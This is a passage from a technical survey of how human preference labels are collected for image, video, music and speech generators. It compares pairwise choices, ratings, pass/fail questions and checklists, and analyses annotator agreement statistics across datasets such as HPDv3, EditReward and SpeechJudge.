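For some criteria, developers mainly want to know the absolute level of quality. *AVGen-Bench* (2026), a test of models that generate video with sound, includes prompts that ask for written words on screen. If two models both produce gibberish, a comparison ends in a tie, which doesn't show that both failed. Annotators therefore rated the text as good, OK or poor, but compared pairs for speech quality and overall fit to the prompt. The "both bad" answer in Hugging Face's image dataset also records when both outputs fail.

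A project that collects both pairwise choices and ratings needs a rule for when they conflict. In *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite*, annotators compared videos in pairs and also rated each one from 1 to 5 for task completion, reasoning and visual quality. If the ratings clearly favoured one video but the annotator had chosen the other, the researchers changed the choice to match the ratings. For the paintings, the pairwise choices decided the order instead. Relying on ratings makes sense for a video of a maze, since a viewer can see from that video alone whether the path reaches the exit. It would be harder to defend for beauty, because how high a score is depends so much on who gives it.

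Published agreement figures can make ratings look far more reliable than pairwise choices when they are not. *MSBench* (2026), a test of generated videos with several shots, reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.36 for pairwise choices and an ICC of 0.68 for ratings of aesthetics, the lowest ICC of any criterion. But the ICC describes the average of five people's ratings, while the kappa describes individual choices. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.30 for one person's rating of aesthetics. That is close to the kappa for pairwise choices, although an ICC and a kappa are still different measures.

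### Pass/fail questions about video

A pass/fail question is simpler than a rating. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoliReward* that the usual pairwise choices and ratings are both noisy for video, because two videos from the same prompt are often too similar to compare and annotators cannot agree on what separates a 3 from a 4. They instead asked annotators whether a video passed or failed on one of three criteria: deformed subjects, physical plausibility and fit to the prompt.

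To test the idea, they had five annotators label a sample of their data in both ways. The last two rows of this table follow from the first two:

| | Pass/fail | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 77.3% | 54.7% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Implied chance agreement | 55% | 30% |
| Agreement above chance | 22 points | 24 points |

Chance agreement comes from turning the kappa formula around:

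expected agreement = (raw agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

Kappa is (0.773 − 0.493) / (1 − 0.493), or about 0.55, for pass/fail, and (0.547 − 0.349) / (1 − 0.349), or about 0.30, for pairs. Most of the 23-point difference in raw agreement comes from chance agreement, which is 14 points higher for pass/fail. The annotators also beat chance by more on pass/fail, by 28 points out of a possible 51, compared with 20 out of 65 on pairs.

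The annotators must have had at least four possible answers, because the expected agreement was 0.30, and in Fleiss' kappa it cannot fall below 0.50 with two answers or 0.33 with three. Lian and colleagues do not list the answers, but elsewhere in the paper they distinguish a tie between two good videos from a tie between two bad ones. The options may therefore have been the first video, the second, both good and both bad. If so, the annotators had to judge how good the videos were as well as which was better, and some of the disagreement could be about which kind of tie to choose. A choice between two videos with no tie option might have had a higher kappa.

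The sample was also small, at about 70 to 75 videos and 60 pairs, judging by the slight gap between alpha and Fleiss' kappa, which narrows as the number of labels grows. With so few items, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly ±0.1, so the difference between 0.49 and 0.35 could be partly due to chance.

Lian and colleagues also point to VideoScore, a 2024 project whose video ratings had a Fleiss' kappa below 0.1 in one trial. That is weak evidence against ratings, because Fleiss' kappa counts any two different ratings as a disagreement, however close they are.

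### Making pairs from passes and fails

Pass/fail labels are easy to turn into preference labels. Any video that passed counts as better than any video that failed, so six passes and four fails yield 24 pairs from 10 answers. Lian and colleagues also pair videos from different prompts. For example, a passing video of a woman at a desk can be the winner against a failing video of a man doing squats. This lets them use prompts with only one video, which can't be used in ordinary comparisons.

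Because some prompts are harder than others, a reward model trained on pairs from different prompts could learn to give high scores to calm scenes and low scores to gymnastics. The researchers tested this by training reward models on same-prompt pairs and on different-prompt pairs. On videos from newer generators, accuracy for deformity and physical plausibility was 79.2% with same-prompt pairs and 79.5% with different-prompt pairs. For fit to the prompt, it was 59.3% and 60.3%. Using different-prompt pairs did not visibly reduce accuracy, although accuracy for fit to the prompt was low either way.

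Pass/fail labels do not record any difference between two videos with the same label. Lian and colleagues do not treat two failed videos as tied, because one may show a slightly bent finger and the other a melting face. They treat two passes as a tie for some criteria, and suggest first asking whether videos that both pass are equally good. Two videos that pass on deformity nearly are, because a body without visible defects leaves little to improve. Videos that pass on beauty can still differ in how beautiful they are, and a pass/fail label would discard most of what the developer wanted to learn.

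### Do the two experiments conflict?

Zhao and colleagues found pairwise comparisons more consistent than five-point ratings, while Lian and colleagues found them less consistent than pass/fail questions. Agreement on the pairwise comparisons was similar in the two experiments, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.37 for the paintings and 0.35 for the videos. The two results would be compatible if pass/fail questions were the most consistent, followed by pairwise comparisons and then ratings, but neither experiment tested all three.

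The criteria also differed, since the painting experts judged artistic merit while the video annotators mostly looked for faults such as distorted limbs and violations of gravity. A pass/fail question suits faults, which are either visible or not, but artistic merit has no natural line between pass and fail, so each expert would have to draw one. Experts whose average ratings differed by more than a point would probably draw it in different places, and their differences in strictness would again be a problem. This explanation fits the painting results, where the advantage of pairwise choices was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for coloration.

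The pairs also differed in difficulty. Zhao and colleagues deliberately included good, medium and poor paintings, so many of their pairs had a clear winner. Two videos from the same prompt are often close in quality. Videos are also harder to compare because a fault may last for only half a second, while an expert can look back and forth between two paintings.

### Checklists of yes/no questions

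A checklist breaks the judgment of one output into many pass/fail questions. *MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses checklists to test image generators that combine elements from several reference pictures. For each task, the AI model Gemini 3 Pro writes questions about whether the image follows the instructions, keeps the details of the references, fits together plausibly, avoids unrequested changes and looks free of defects. A sample of 100 tasks had about 30 questions each. Five people answered 5,924 of these questions about 800 images, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.88, which is above the strictest of the usual thresholds and far above any figure in this section for pairs or ratings of single images.

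Much of that agreement comes from the choice of questions. Gemini 3 Pro is instructed to avoid subjective questions and ask only about things a viewer can verify by eye, so the annotators seldom see questions on which people would disagree. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that yes/no questions have trouble with artistic preference, creativity and cultural nuance. They also report that checklists produce more agreement than scores, but they measured this among four AI judges. They give no figure for how well the five people would have agreed on scores.

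Splitting a scale into yes/no questions also raises raw agreement, even if annotators' opinions stay the same. Suppose a five-step scale for smooth movement is replaced by four questions, on whether the video reaches step 2, 3, 4 and 5. Two annotators who would choose neighbouring steps on the scale give the same answer to three of the four questions, so their raw agreement rises from 0% to 75%.

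*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses checklists built this way, with 61 questions for images and 64 for videos. Annotators agreed on about 89% of answers, but the paper gives no chance-corrected figure. That agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.79 if the answers to a typical question were evenly split, but about 0.41 if nine in ten were the same. The researchers had to rebalance the yes and no answers before training, so the answers to at least some questions were uneven.

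The work of Xu, Huang and colleagues also offers a test of whether narrow questions leave out part of what people value. If a checklist covers everything that matters, its answers should predict which of two images or videos people prefer overall. They trained a vision-language model to answer the questions, gave each question a weight and added up the weights of the yes answers. Excluding ties, the higher total matched people's preference in 72.1% of one set of video pairs and 59.5% of a set of image pairs. Accuracy rose as they added questions, so the individual questions capture parts of the overall preference.

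The checklist may not be the reason the result was only 59.5%, when guessing would give 50%. PickScore, which learned from choices between whole images, scored only 57.6% on the same image pairs, and the model that answered the checklist questions made mistakes. A cleaner test would have the same people answer the checklist and choose between the whole images.

Even a complete checklist does not show how much each answer should count. For example, it does not settle whether an image with a perfect face and the wrong coat is better than one with the right coat and a slightly odd face. Xu, Huang and colleagues derived their weights from people's choices between whole outputs, including 44,000 pairs of images, so their checklist still depended on pairwise comparisons. Zheng and colleagues set the weights by hand and gave visual quality 10% of the total. Their annotators agreed closely on the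 answers but did not help choose that figure.

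## How people label images and video

Before annotation begins, the developer chooses the prompts, the models that supply the outputs and the annotators. These choices help determine what a label means, and researchers have made them very differently.

### Four image datasets from 2023

Much current practice goes back to four public datasets from 2023. For Pick-a-Pic, users of a web app chose between images made from their own prompts. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators through a labelling company to rate and rank four to nine images per prompt, which produced 136,892 comparisons. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 contractors and collected 798,090 choices for the HPDv2 dataset.

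The fourth dataset, RichHF-18K, also records what was wrong with each image. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) took 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic. Annotators marked the places that looked wrong, clicked the words of the prompt that the image had missed, and gave each image four scores from 1 to 5. Each mark covers a disk with a radius of one-twentieth of the image's height, so a few marks can cover a flaw. The researchers trained a model to predict the marks, then had an image generator repaint only the flawed regions.

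### Choosing the prompts and the models

Prompts from real users show what people want from an image generator, but a few of them can make up much of a dataset. Wu, Hao and colleagues found that 4.7% of the distinct prompts in Pick-a-Pic appeared more than 50 times each, and that these accounted for 34.9% of the rows. To get more variety, Xu, Liu and colleagues selected 10,000 prompts from 1.8 million in DiffusionDB, a public collection. Their program measured how similar the prompts were and repeatedly picked prompts whose close matches it had not yet chosen.

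Users also write prompts that are hard to judge. About 15% of the prompts in DiffusionDB name the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% mention ArtStation, a website for artists. One user asked for the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting that is also hyper-realistic. For HPDv2, ChatGPT rewrote such prompts as plain sentences before the models made any images. It reduced this one to a regal depiction of Isis. That is easier to judge, but it leaves out the oil painting, so the labels no longer show which image would have pleased the user.

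The choice of generative models determines which differences annotators see. Most early datasets contained only images from Stable Diffusion and its variants. For HPDv3, Ma and colleagues used 16 generators and added 57,759 high-quality photographs so that a reward model could also learn from images better than current generators produce.

In reinforcement learning, a reward model has to compare several outputs of the same generator. Most test sets for image-editing reward models pair outputs from different generators, so a reward model could score well by recognising which generator is usually better. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) presents one test for image editors and another for the reward models that score them. The reward-model test includes pairs from the same editor as well as pairs from different editors.

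### Recruiting and testing annotators

Developers often test applicants on images that trusted people have already judged. Ma and colleagues had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs of images. Each applicant then received 20 of these pairs at random and had to get at least 16 right.

People who click at random would pass this test only about 0.6% of the time, but the test is less good at telling careful annotators apart. Someone who matches the reference answers 80% of the time would fail 37% of attempts, while someone who matches them 70% of the time would pass 24%. A longer test would separate the two better.

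An entry test also selects for taste. Agreement among the artists was only 80%, so several of them had probably given some of the "wrong" answers too. Wu, Hao and colleagues were more lenient. Their applicants ranked 300 groups of images, and those who often disagreed with the checkers could still be hired if they explained their choices well. The team hired 61% of applicants and deliberately used people without training in art.

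A strict hiring test therefore raises agreement partly because it selects annotators with similar tastes. This does little harm when they are labeling errors such as misspelled signs or extra fingers, but it makes their labels for beauty more consistent without making them more representative of the generator's users.

### Instructions and display

Instructions need to cover cases where the criteria conflict. The annotators for ImageReward first ticked boxes for problems such as distorted bodies, then rated each image from 1 to 7 for fit to the prompt, fidelity and overall quality, and finally ranked the images. The guidelines settled some conflicts in advance. For example, annotators were to rank a less toxic image above a more toxic one, even if the more toxic one fitted the prompt better.

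The ranking form could also force annotators to declare ties. They sorted the images into five slots, with at most two images in each. Anyone ranking nine images therefore had to put two images in each of four slots, which meant declaring exactly four ties, whether or not they saw any.

Ma and colleagues left more to the annotator's judgment. Their instructions name detail, artistry and a few other qualities, then ask which image the annotator prefers overall. They also tell annotators to ignore image size and not to judge by fit to the prompt alone. Annotators still disagreed under ImageReward's more detailed rules. Two annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs on average, and two of the researchers who had designed the task agreed on 71.2%.

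Annotators should not know which model made an image, and each model's images should appear equally often on the left and the right. Otherwise, a model's reputation or a habit of clicking on the left can be mistaken for a preference. An image's shape can also reveal which image is a photograph, so when a pair included one, Ma and colleagues gave the generated image the same proportions.

Pick-a-Pic's comparisons cannot be fully blind, because the winning image stays on the screen while a new one replaces the loser. Users know which image they chose last time. Some may be reluctant to change their minds and others may be curious about the new image, and shuffling the positions would not remove either effect.

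### Several judgments per item

With a fixed budget, a developer can collect one label per item for many items or several labels per item for fewer. Wu, Hao and colleagues took the first approach for their training set, where each of the 107,515 groups of four images was ranked by one annotator, and the second for their test set, where each of the 400 groups was ranked by ten. It makes sense to spend more per group on the test set, because an error there affects the score of every reward model tested on it.

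| Dataset | Who judges each item | How the developers handle errors and disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | The user who wrote the prompt | Ban users who judge too fast |
| ImageReward | An annotator, then an inspector | Send invalid answers to someone else |
| HPDv2, training | 1 annotator | Check at least 10% of tasks |
| HPDv2, test | 10 annotators | Keep all the answers |
| RichHF-18K | 3 annotators | Average the scores and marks, take a majority vote on words |
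| HPDv3 | 9 to 19 annotators | Train only on pairs with high confidence |

HPDv3 contains 1.17 million comparisons. Some are choices by users of the image generator Midjourney, who picked their favourite of four images, rather than judgments by 9 to 19 annotators. The final reward model was trained on 1.52 million pairs, including some from older datasets. Of these, 652,000 (43%) came from the new annotation process and passed its confidence filter. Those 652,000 pairs required at least 5.9 million answers, while the training part of HPDv2 required 107,515 ranked lists.

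Ma and colleagues write that every decision met a 90% agreement threshold, but also that they trained on pairs with a confidence above 95%. Pairs may have needed 90% to enter the dataset and 95% to enter training. Confidence is not simply the share of votes, because in one of their examples eight of nine annotators (88.9%) chose the same answer and the confidence was 0.98. The calculation may give more weight to annotators with better records, since the same example lists a capability score for one of them.

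The paper also reports that average convergence, a measure of agreement between annotators, rose from 59.9% in HPDv2 to 76.5% in HPDv3. The 76.5% probably includes pairs that the filter later removed, because if every pair had met a 90% vote threshold, two randomly chosen annotators would have agreed at least 80% of the time.

The average agreement of 59.9% given for HPDv2 is harder to explain. Only its test set had several annotators per item, and Wu, Hao and colleagues reported agreement on that set for every combination of image sources. The lowest figure was 61.6% and the average was about 78%, so the 59.9% must come from a different calculation. The reported improvement of 17 percentage points may therefore reflect a different measure as well as better labels.

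### Users and hired annotators

Users who label their own images know what they wanted from the prompt, and they work for free. By the time Kirstain and colleagues wrote their paper, 6,394 people had made 968,965 choices in the Pick-a-Pic app, an average of about 150 each.

The developer has much less control over volunteers. Kirstain and colleagues required a Google or Discord login, capped the number of choices per person and banned people who judged unreasonably fast or had several copies of the app open. They could not give users an entry test or a long list of criteria without driving them away. In a pilot, they tried showing four images with no tie option, two images with no tie option and two images with a tie option. They chose the last, which had the highest agreement and kept users most engaged.

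An experiment by Ma and colleagues gives some idea of how much the source matters. They trained the same type of reward model separately on Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and HPDv2, then tested each version on all three datasets:

| Trained on | Accuracy on Pick-a-Pic | Accuracy on ImageReward | Accuracy on HPDv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic (users) | 70.6% | 61.0% | 80.2% |
| ImageReward (hired) | 64.4% | 65.5% | 80.5% |
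| HPDv2 (hired) | 64.4% | 62.6% | 82.3% |

On Pick-a-Pic, labels from users were about six points better than labels from hired annotators at predicting other users' choices. On HPDv2, the three sources differed by only about two points. The datasets also differ in their prompts and images, so the gap on Pick-a-Pic does not measure the effect of the annotators alone. But it fits the idea that users' choices reflect something hired annotators cannot see. A developer who wants to please a particular app's users has good reason to collect their clicks. Hired annotators are better suited to finding faults, which takes patience more than knowledge of what the user had in mind.

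### Edited images

An image editing model has to follow the instruction and preserve the rest of the image, and it can do one by failing at the other. If the instruction is to turn a blue coat red, a model that returns the original photograph preserves everything but ignores the instruction, while a model that draws a new person in a red coat follows the instruction but loses the original person. If annotators record only which edit is better, their labels don't show which of these failures a model trained on them should avoid.

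The second kind of failure is common. *SpatialReward* (Long, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that current editing models often carry out the instruction but damage the rest of the image. In one example, an edit also removed a doctor's mask and changed a patient's pose. Annotators can easily miss such damage because they have to compare the whole image with the original, including the parts the instruction does not mention. A separate question about preservation makes them check those parts.

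The criteria in *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* are instruction following, visual consistency and visual quality. Consistency covers both the unedited regions and the features of the edited object that should stay the same, such as a person's face.

*EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used only two scores, each from 1 to 4, for instruction following and visual quality. The team collected 9,557 images with editing instructions and had six editing models produce 12 versions of each. Annotators scored seven of the 12. Unrequested changes lower the instruction-following score, so a 2 for instruction following can mean a half-finished edit or a finished one that altered something else.

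Their agreement figures show how the two scores differ:

| Data | Fleiss' kappa, instruction | Fleiss' kappa, quality | Alpha, instruction | Alpha, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 0.416 | 0.320 | 0.676 | 0.572 |
| Test set | 0.396 | 0.316 | 0.662 | 0.611 |
| All data | 0.399 | 0.311 | 0.669 | 0.597 |

Kappa is much lower than alpha because it counts near misses on the four-point scale as full disagreements. On both measures, people agreed more about whether an edit followed the instruction than about how good it looked. The difference is modest, but it appears in every row. Alpha for instruction following is close to 0.67, Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions, and alpha for visual quality is below that minimum.

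The second row is more reliable because three people scored every image in the test set. Only one person scored each training image, so the figures in the first row must come from a subset that more people scored, perhaps during the routine cross-checks.

The second dataset in *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass*, which has 2,251 pairs for testing reward models, was filtered by a much stricter rule. Three annotators proposed the pairs and discussed unclear cases. Five annotators then checked each pair, and it stayed in the dataset only if all five agreed. If each checker independently had a 90% chance of confirming a pair, 59% of pairs would remain. At 80%, 33% would remain. The rule produces a test set with few wrong labels, but like the filter for HPDv3, it removes many close comparisons.

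Long and colleagues kept more disputed items in their own test set. Five annotators placed each edit in a good, medium or poor tier, and the majority decided, with discussion where necessary. This keeps edits on which one or two annotators disagreed, but a different group of five might have labeled some of them differently.

### What time adds to video

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the largest public description of video labelling from this period in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*. They used 12 generators to make 108,000 videos from 16,000 prompts, then arranged them in 182,000 pairs, each with videos from two different generators. Annotators compared each pair separately on visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt, choosing one video or a tie each time. They also rated every video from 1 to 5.

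Three people judged each pair. If they disagreed, a reviewer decided the label. This keeps difficult pairs in the dataset, but their labels often depend on one person's opinion. Keeping all three answers would let the reward model learn which pairs were close.

Unlike images, videos take time to play. Most of the clips last about five seconds, so playing both videos in a pair once takes about ten. In two examples that Ma and colleagues give for images, annotators took an average of 5.7 and 9.6 seconds to make the whole comparison. With three annotators per pair, watching all 182,000 pairs once takes about 1,500 hours, and annotators may well need to watch more than once to answer three questions.

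Brief faults can also make annotators disagree. One may see a hand melt into a cup while another is watching the face, and they give different answers although they would agree about the hand if both had seen it. Replays and slow motion help people catch these faults, but a reward model can miss them too. The model trained by Liu, Liu and colleagues receives only two frames per second, so a fault that lasts a quarter of a second can fall between frames. The human label would then be correct, but the model could not learn the reason for it.

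The separate labels are useful because motion and sharpness can conflict. A nearly still video is easier to keep sharp than one of a running dog, so a single overall label could train a generator to produce as little motion as possible. The guidelines therefore assign everything a still frame shows, such as clarity and detail, to visual quality. Motion quality covers stability, physical plausibility and whether there is enough movement.

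Training can affect these qualities differently. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained one generator in two ways that differed in a single setting. On one set of prompts, the first version beat the untrained generator 93% of the time on visual quality and 69% on motion. The second version won 88% of the time on visual quality and 82% on motion. The same trade-off appeared on a second set of prompts but not on a third. In another test, they steered the generator towards visual quality and motion alone, and it won only 27% of comparisons on fit to the prompt. A reward model scored all these comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than human votes would be.

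### Why labels on older generators go stale

Better video generators make preference labels on older videos less useful, though no less accurate. Early generators produced short, blurry clips with obvious glitches, and people mostly preferred the clip with fewer glitches. Newer generators seldom make those errors, so a reward model has to judge finer detail and longer movements, and the old labels contain little information about these.

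Liu, Liu and colleagues tested several reward models on two sets of human labels, one mostly on older generators and one on newer ones. Ties do not count in these figures:

| Reward model | Accuracy on older videos | Accuracy on newer videos |
|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 71.7% | 50.2% |
| VisionReward | 72.4% | 67.6% |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues' model | 72.9% | 73.6% |

VideoScore was trained on one- to three-second clips from older generators, and on newer videos it did no better than guessing. VisionReward, which scores videos with a checklist, lost only about five points. Its training data included videos from some recent open generators, and its questions about specific faults may also transfer better than overall scores. The three models also differ in design, so the age of the labels is probably not the only cause of the gap.

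The experiment on image datasets is better controlled, because the type of reward model stayed the same. On test pairs from HPDv3, the model reached 66.6% when trained on HPDv2, 64.9% when trained on Pick-a-Pic, and 76.9% when trained on the full mixture with HPDv3. Part of the gain must come from training on labels collected in the same way as the test labels, and part from having more labels.

Newer datasets also become outdated. The newest generator in the video dataset of Liu, Liu and colleagues dates from September 2024, so their argument about older datasets now applies to their own. Labels for lasting criteria, such as whether the output shows all three dogs the prompt asked for, should stay useful longer than labels that mostly reflect the typical faults of one generation of models.

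### Correcting text answers about images

Comparing two long descriptions of a photograph is also difficult because both may contain errors. One may give the wrong time on a clock, while the other may mention a person in the background who isn't there. Annotators have to decide which error is worse, and a model trained on their choice could learn to repeat the error in the preferred description.

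*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) asked annotators to correct the model's answer instead. The annotator rewrites only the false parts, and the corrected version is then paired with the original as the preferred answer. If the model wrote that a clock shows three when it shows five, the two answers differ in one word. Length, tone and vocabulary are otherwise the same, so training on the pair doesn't teach the model to prefer one answer for those features. The researchers also gave the corrected words more weight in training.

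Annotators corrected answers to about 1,400 prompts. The average answer had 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages. Of the corrections, 41% concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. After training, the share of image descriptions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. People also checked a different set of answers for errors of every kind, and the share with at least one error fell from 74.7% to 55.5%.

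Another model, LLaVA-RLHF, was trained on about 10,000 ordinary comparisons and still made errors in 38.1% and 72.6% of cases on the same two tests. This suggests models learn more from a correction than from a comparison. But the two projects started from different models, and Yu and colleagues made other changes to their training, such as no longer cropping images in ways that could cut out an object mentioned in the text. Corrections also don't capture every flaw, because a dull description with no false statements needs no correction, even if it leaves out the most important thing in the picture.

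Annotators can also mark errors without rewriting them. The survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025) describes M-HalDetect, a dataset of 16,000 examples with errors analyzed down to single clauses. Marking is less work than rewriting, but it does not supply the right answer. For Meta's Llama 3.1, annotators compared answers on a seven-point scale and could then edit the one they chose.

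*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combined most of these methods. More than 50 annotators worked for two months on about 30,000 questions about images and video. They scored each answer for helpfulness, accuracy and ethics, ranked the answers and wrote down their reasons, which produced over 120,000 pairs. The 9,575 questions that called for long answers about images took more than eight minutes each on average, or nearly 1,300 hours in total.

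They also had a rule for ties. If all the answers were equally bad, the annotator wrote a correct one to serve as the winner. If all were equally good, the annotator inserted errors into one of them to make a loser. This yields a usable pair from every question, even those that no model could answer. But invented errors may not resemble the errors the model makes, and training against them may teach the model little. Answers written from scratch carry the risk that the developers of Index SLM met with human-written refusals, whose wording their model would hardly ever have produced. Corrections avoid most of that risk because they leave the rest of the model's wording unchanged.

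## How people label speech, music and other audio

An annotator can look back and forth between two images but has to hear two sounds one after the other. They compare the second clip with a memory of the first, so the order can affect their answer. Playback time also limits how fast they can work, as it does for video.

### How much of a clip people hear

Some projects make annotators listen to each recording in full. The form in *VoiceStar* (2025), a paper on speech synthesis, unlocks the answer buttons only after the recordings have played to the end. On Music Arena, a website where users compare songs from two AI generators, users could vote after listening to at least four seconds of each track (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025, *Music Arena*). The site logs every press of play and pause, so researchers can check how much each voter heard.

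Annotators who are allowed to stop a clip early usually do. For *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) had 31 annotators compare 4,027 pairs of AI-generated music clips and recorded how long they listened. The median clip lasted 30 seconds and the average was 69 seconds, but the median listening time was 13.5 seconds per clip, including replays. That may be enough to notice distortion or a robotic voice. But under the guidelines, annotators also had to consider the music's structure and progression, which are hard to judge from 13 seconds of a song.

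Waiting time and track length can also influence votes. Music Arena waits until both tracks are ready before it plays either, so a fast generator gains no advantage, and it hides how long each track is.

### From listening tests to preference labels

Audio engineers ran listening tests long before anyone trained models on preferences, and three of their formats are still in use.

The mean opinion score (MOS) comes from tests of telephone quality. Each listener rates one clip at a time from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the score is the average over all listeners. *Computational Narrative Understanding for Expressive Text-to-Speech* (2025) uses a typical form, in which 5 means completely natural speech, 3 means equally natural and unnatural, and 1 means completely unnatural.

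For a comparison mean opinion score (CMOS), the listener hears two clips and says which is better and by how much. VoiceStar's form has seven options, from "A is much more natural" through "equally natural" to "B is much more natural". In *Toward Human-Aligned Judgement of Speech Emotion Similarity* (2026), five annotators also use a seven-step scale, but they judge which of two clips is closer in emotion to a reference, so they have to keep three clips in mind.

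MUSHRA (multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor) is a standard test for compressed audio. Listeners score several versions of a recording from 0 to 100 and can switch freely between them and the original, which puts less strain on memory. One version is a hidden copy of the original, and at least one other is a deliberately muffled "anchor". Researchers can exclude listeners who often give the hidden original a low score. The test is harder to use for music generators, because a song made from a text prompt has no original.

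All three formats can supply preference labels. A developer can turn a comparison score into a label by ignoring the size of the difference. MUSHRA scores provide a label for every pair of versions, all from one person using one scale. Mean opinion scores are riskier, because the two ratings in a pair may come from different people or different days. In *TuneJury*, a paper on a reward model for music, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that people use rating scales differently from one another and from one session to the next, especially for music. When they made pairs from professional musicians' ratings of songs, they kept only pairs whose average ratings differed by at least half a point.

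One trial can collect both a choice and ratings. In *TurnNat* (2026), three listeners hear two versions of a conversation, one altered to disrupt the speakers' turn-taking. They choose the more natural version, then rate both for naturalness and for audible editing faults. The fault ratings show whether listeners were reacting to the turn-taking or to a bad edit.

### The same words, read and heard

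Developers often make speech preference data by having a synthetic voice read out answers from a text dataset. Broukhim and colleagues, who reported a position-coded alpha close to zero, tested whether people judge the answers the same way when they hear them as when they read them.

One study used 100 prompts from PRISM, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots, and two answers to each. A synthetic voice read out all 200 answers. Of the 94 participants who remained after an attention check, 48 read the answers and 46 listened to them. Each person judged up to 20 prompts. Both groups received the two answers one after the other, and listeners had to play each one in full before they could skip or replay. Everyone rated the answers on a slider from 1 to 100 with the numbers hidden, then chose one answer or declared a tie.

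| | Speech | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Average raters per answer | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| ICC(2,1), one rater | 0.312 | 0.241 |
| ICC(2,k), average of all raters | 0.806 | 0.738 |
| Spearman–Brown prediction for the average | 0.807 | 0.739 |
| Average time per prompt | 136 seconds | 79 seconds |
| Average rating gap when choosing a winner | 28 points | 42 points |

The prediction for speech is 9.2 × 0.312 / (1 + 8.2 × 0.312) = 0.807, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding. By the same formula, reaching a reliability of 0.75, which is good by a common guideline, would take seven listeners or ten readers. The higher reliability of speech may be due to chance, though, as the difference was not statistically significant.

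The text and speech groups' average ratings favoured the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts, when coin flips would give about 50, but much of the disagreement could be noise. For 30 of the prompts, the researchers repeatedly split each group in half at random and compared the halves. The halves favoured the same answer 54% of the time in the text group and 56% in the speech group. With so little agreement within each group, the low agreement between them doesn't show that text labels are useless for speech.

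These low figures are compatible with the high ICCs. The halves had only four or five raters per answer, and ratings of these 30 prompts were less reliable than ratings of the full set. The ICC also rises when raters agree about differences between prompts, whereas a preference label depends on agreement about which answer to the same prompt is better. For example, raters can agree that both answers about fish are good and both answers about wrestling are poor without agreeing which answer about fish is better.

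Some prompts still suggest real differences between reading and listening. When one user asked for an interesting fact about fish, readers preferred an answer with three facts to an answer with one, by 82 points to 48, while listeners preferred the single fact by 91 to 58. Another answer recommended something to watch but then continued into an invented dialogue. Readers rated it about as highly as the alternative, at 68 against 66, but listeners, who couldn't skip the dialogue as readers could, gave it 34 against 75. These two prompts are among the most extreme of the 100, so typical differences are smaller. The winner also changed between reading and listening more often on the 40 prompts that made sense only with the previous turn of the conversation (68%) than on the rest (35%).

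Both groups rated longer answers higher, but this tendency was about 40% stronger among readers. Both also favoured the second answer by about 2.6 points, with no clear difference between speech and text. This suggests that the bias comes from presenting answers in sequence, not from sound. Developers can avoid it for text by showing the answers side by side, but they can't do this for audio. Randomising the order stops the bias from favouring one model, but it doesn't remove the error from individual labels.

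Listeners also chose a winner at smaller rating gaps than readers did. A developer who converts ratings to labels by treating every gap under 30 points as a tie would therefore discard more real preferences in speech than in text. The flat voice may explain part of this difference. In a follow-up with 30 prompts, the average rating gap was 29 points with the flat voice, 37 with a more expressive one and 41 for text.

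Broukhim and colleagues also had three AI models rate the answers. People tended to agree more with one another when a model's ratings of two answers were further apart, although the correlations were only 0.23 to 0.40. On the 20% of prompts where GPT-4o's ratings were furthest apart, the answer one person rated higher was also the whole group's winner 76% of the time for speech and 78% for text. On the 20% where they were closest, this fell to 52% for speech and 49% for text, about what guessing would give. AI ratings can therefore help a developer decide which pairs need more annotators, even if people supply all the labels.

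The experiment used a common method of making speech data but did not test natural conversation. The answers were written to be read, and the synthetic voices lacked the hesitation and emotion of real speakers. All participants lived in the United States, and the researchers removed offensive and distressing material.

### Which voice sounds more natural

For *SpeechJudge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 69 professional annotators in China spent two months comparing 99,000 pairs of synthetic speech clips. Each pair contains two readings of the same text in Chinese, English or a mixture. Annotators first marked each clip pass or fail on whether it contained all the right words and no others, then compared the two clips for naturalness on a five-step scale. The researchers put the market value of this work at about $70,000, or roughly 28 cents per label.

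The instructions told annotators to consider intonation, rhythm and stress, but the five-point form described earlier tells listeners to ignore emotion and prosody, which includes all three. Two projects can therefore report "naturalness" scores that measure different things.

Two people judged each pair, and a third judged it if they disagreed. Pairs received 2.49 labels on average, so about half needed a third person. To measure agreement, the researchers reduced the five-step scale to three answers: first clip, second clip or tie.

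| Speech | Raw agreement with ties | Raw agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, Chinese | 55.5% | 74.4% |
| Regular, English | 54.9% | 61.7% |
| Expressive, Chinese | 49.5% | 73.0% |
| Expressive, English | 50.2% | 59.9% |
| Expressive, mixed languages | 36.3% | 62.5% |
| All | 50.7% | 69.0% |

If the first and second clips won equally often, 69.0% agreement without ties would give a kappa of 0.38. For regular speech, kappa would be 0.49 in Chinese and 0.23 in English.

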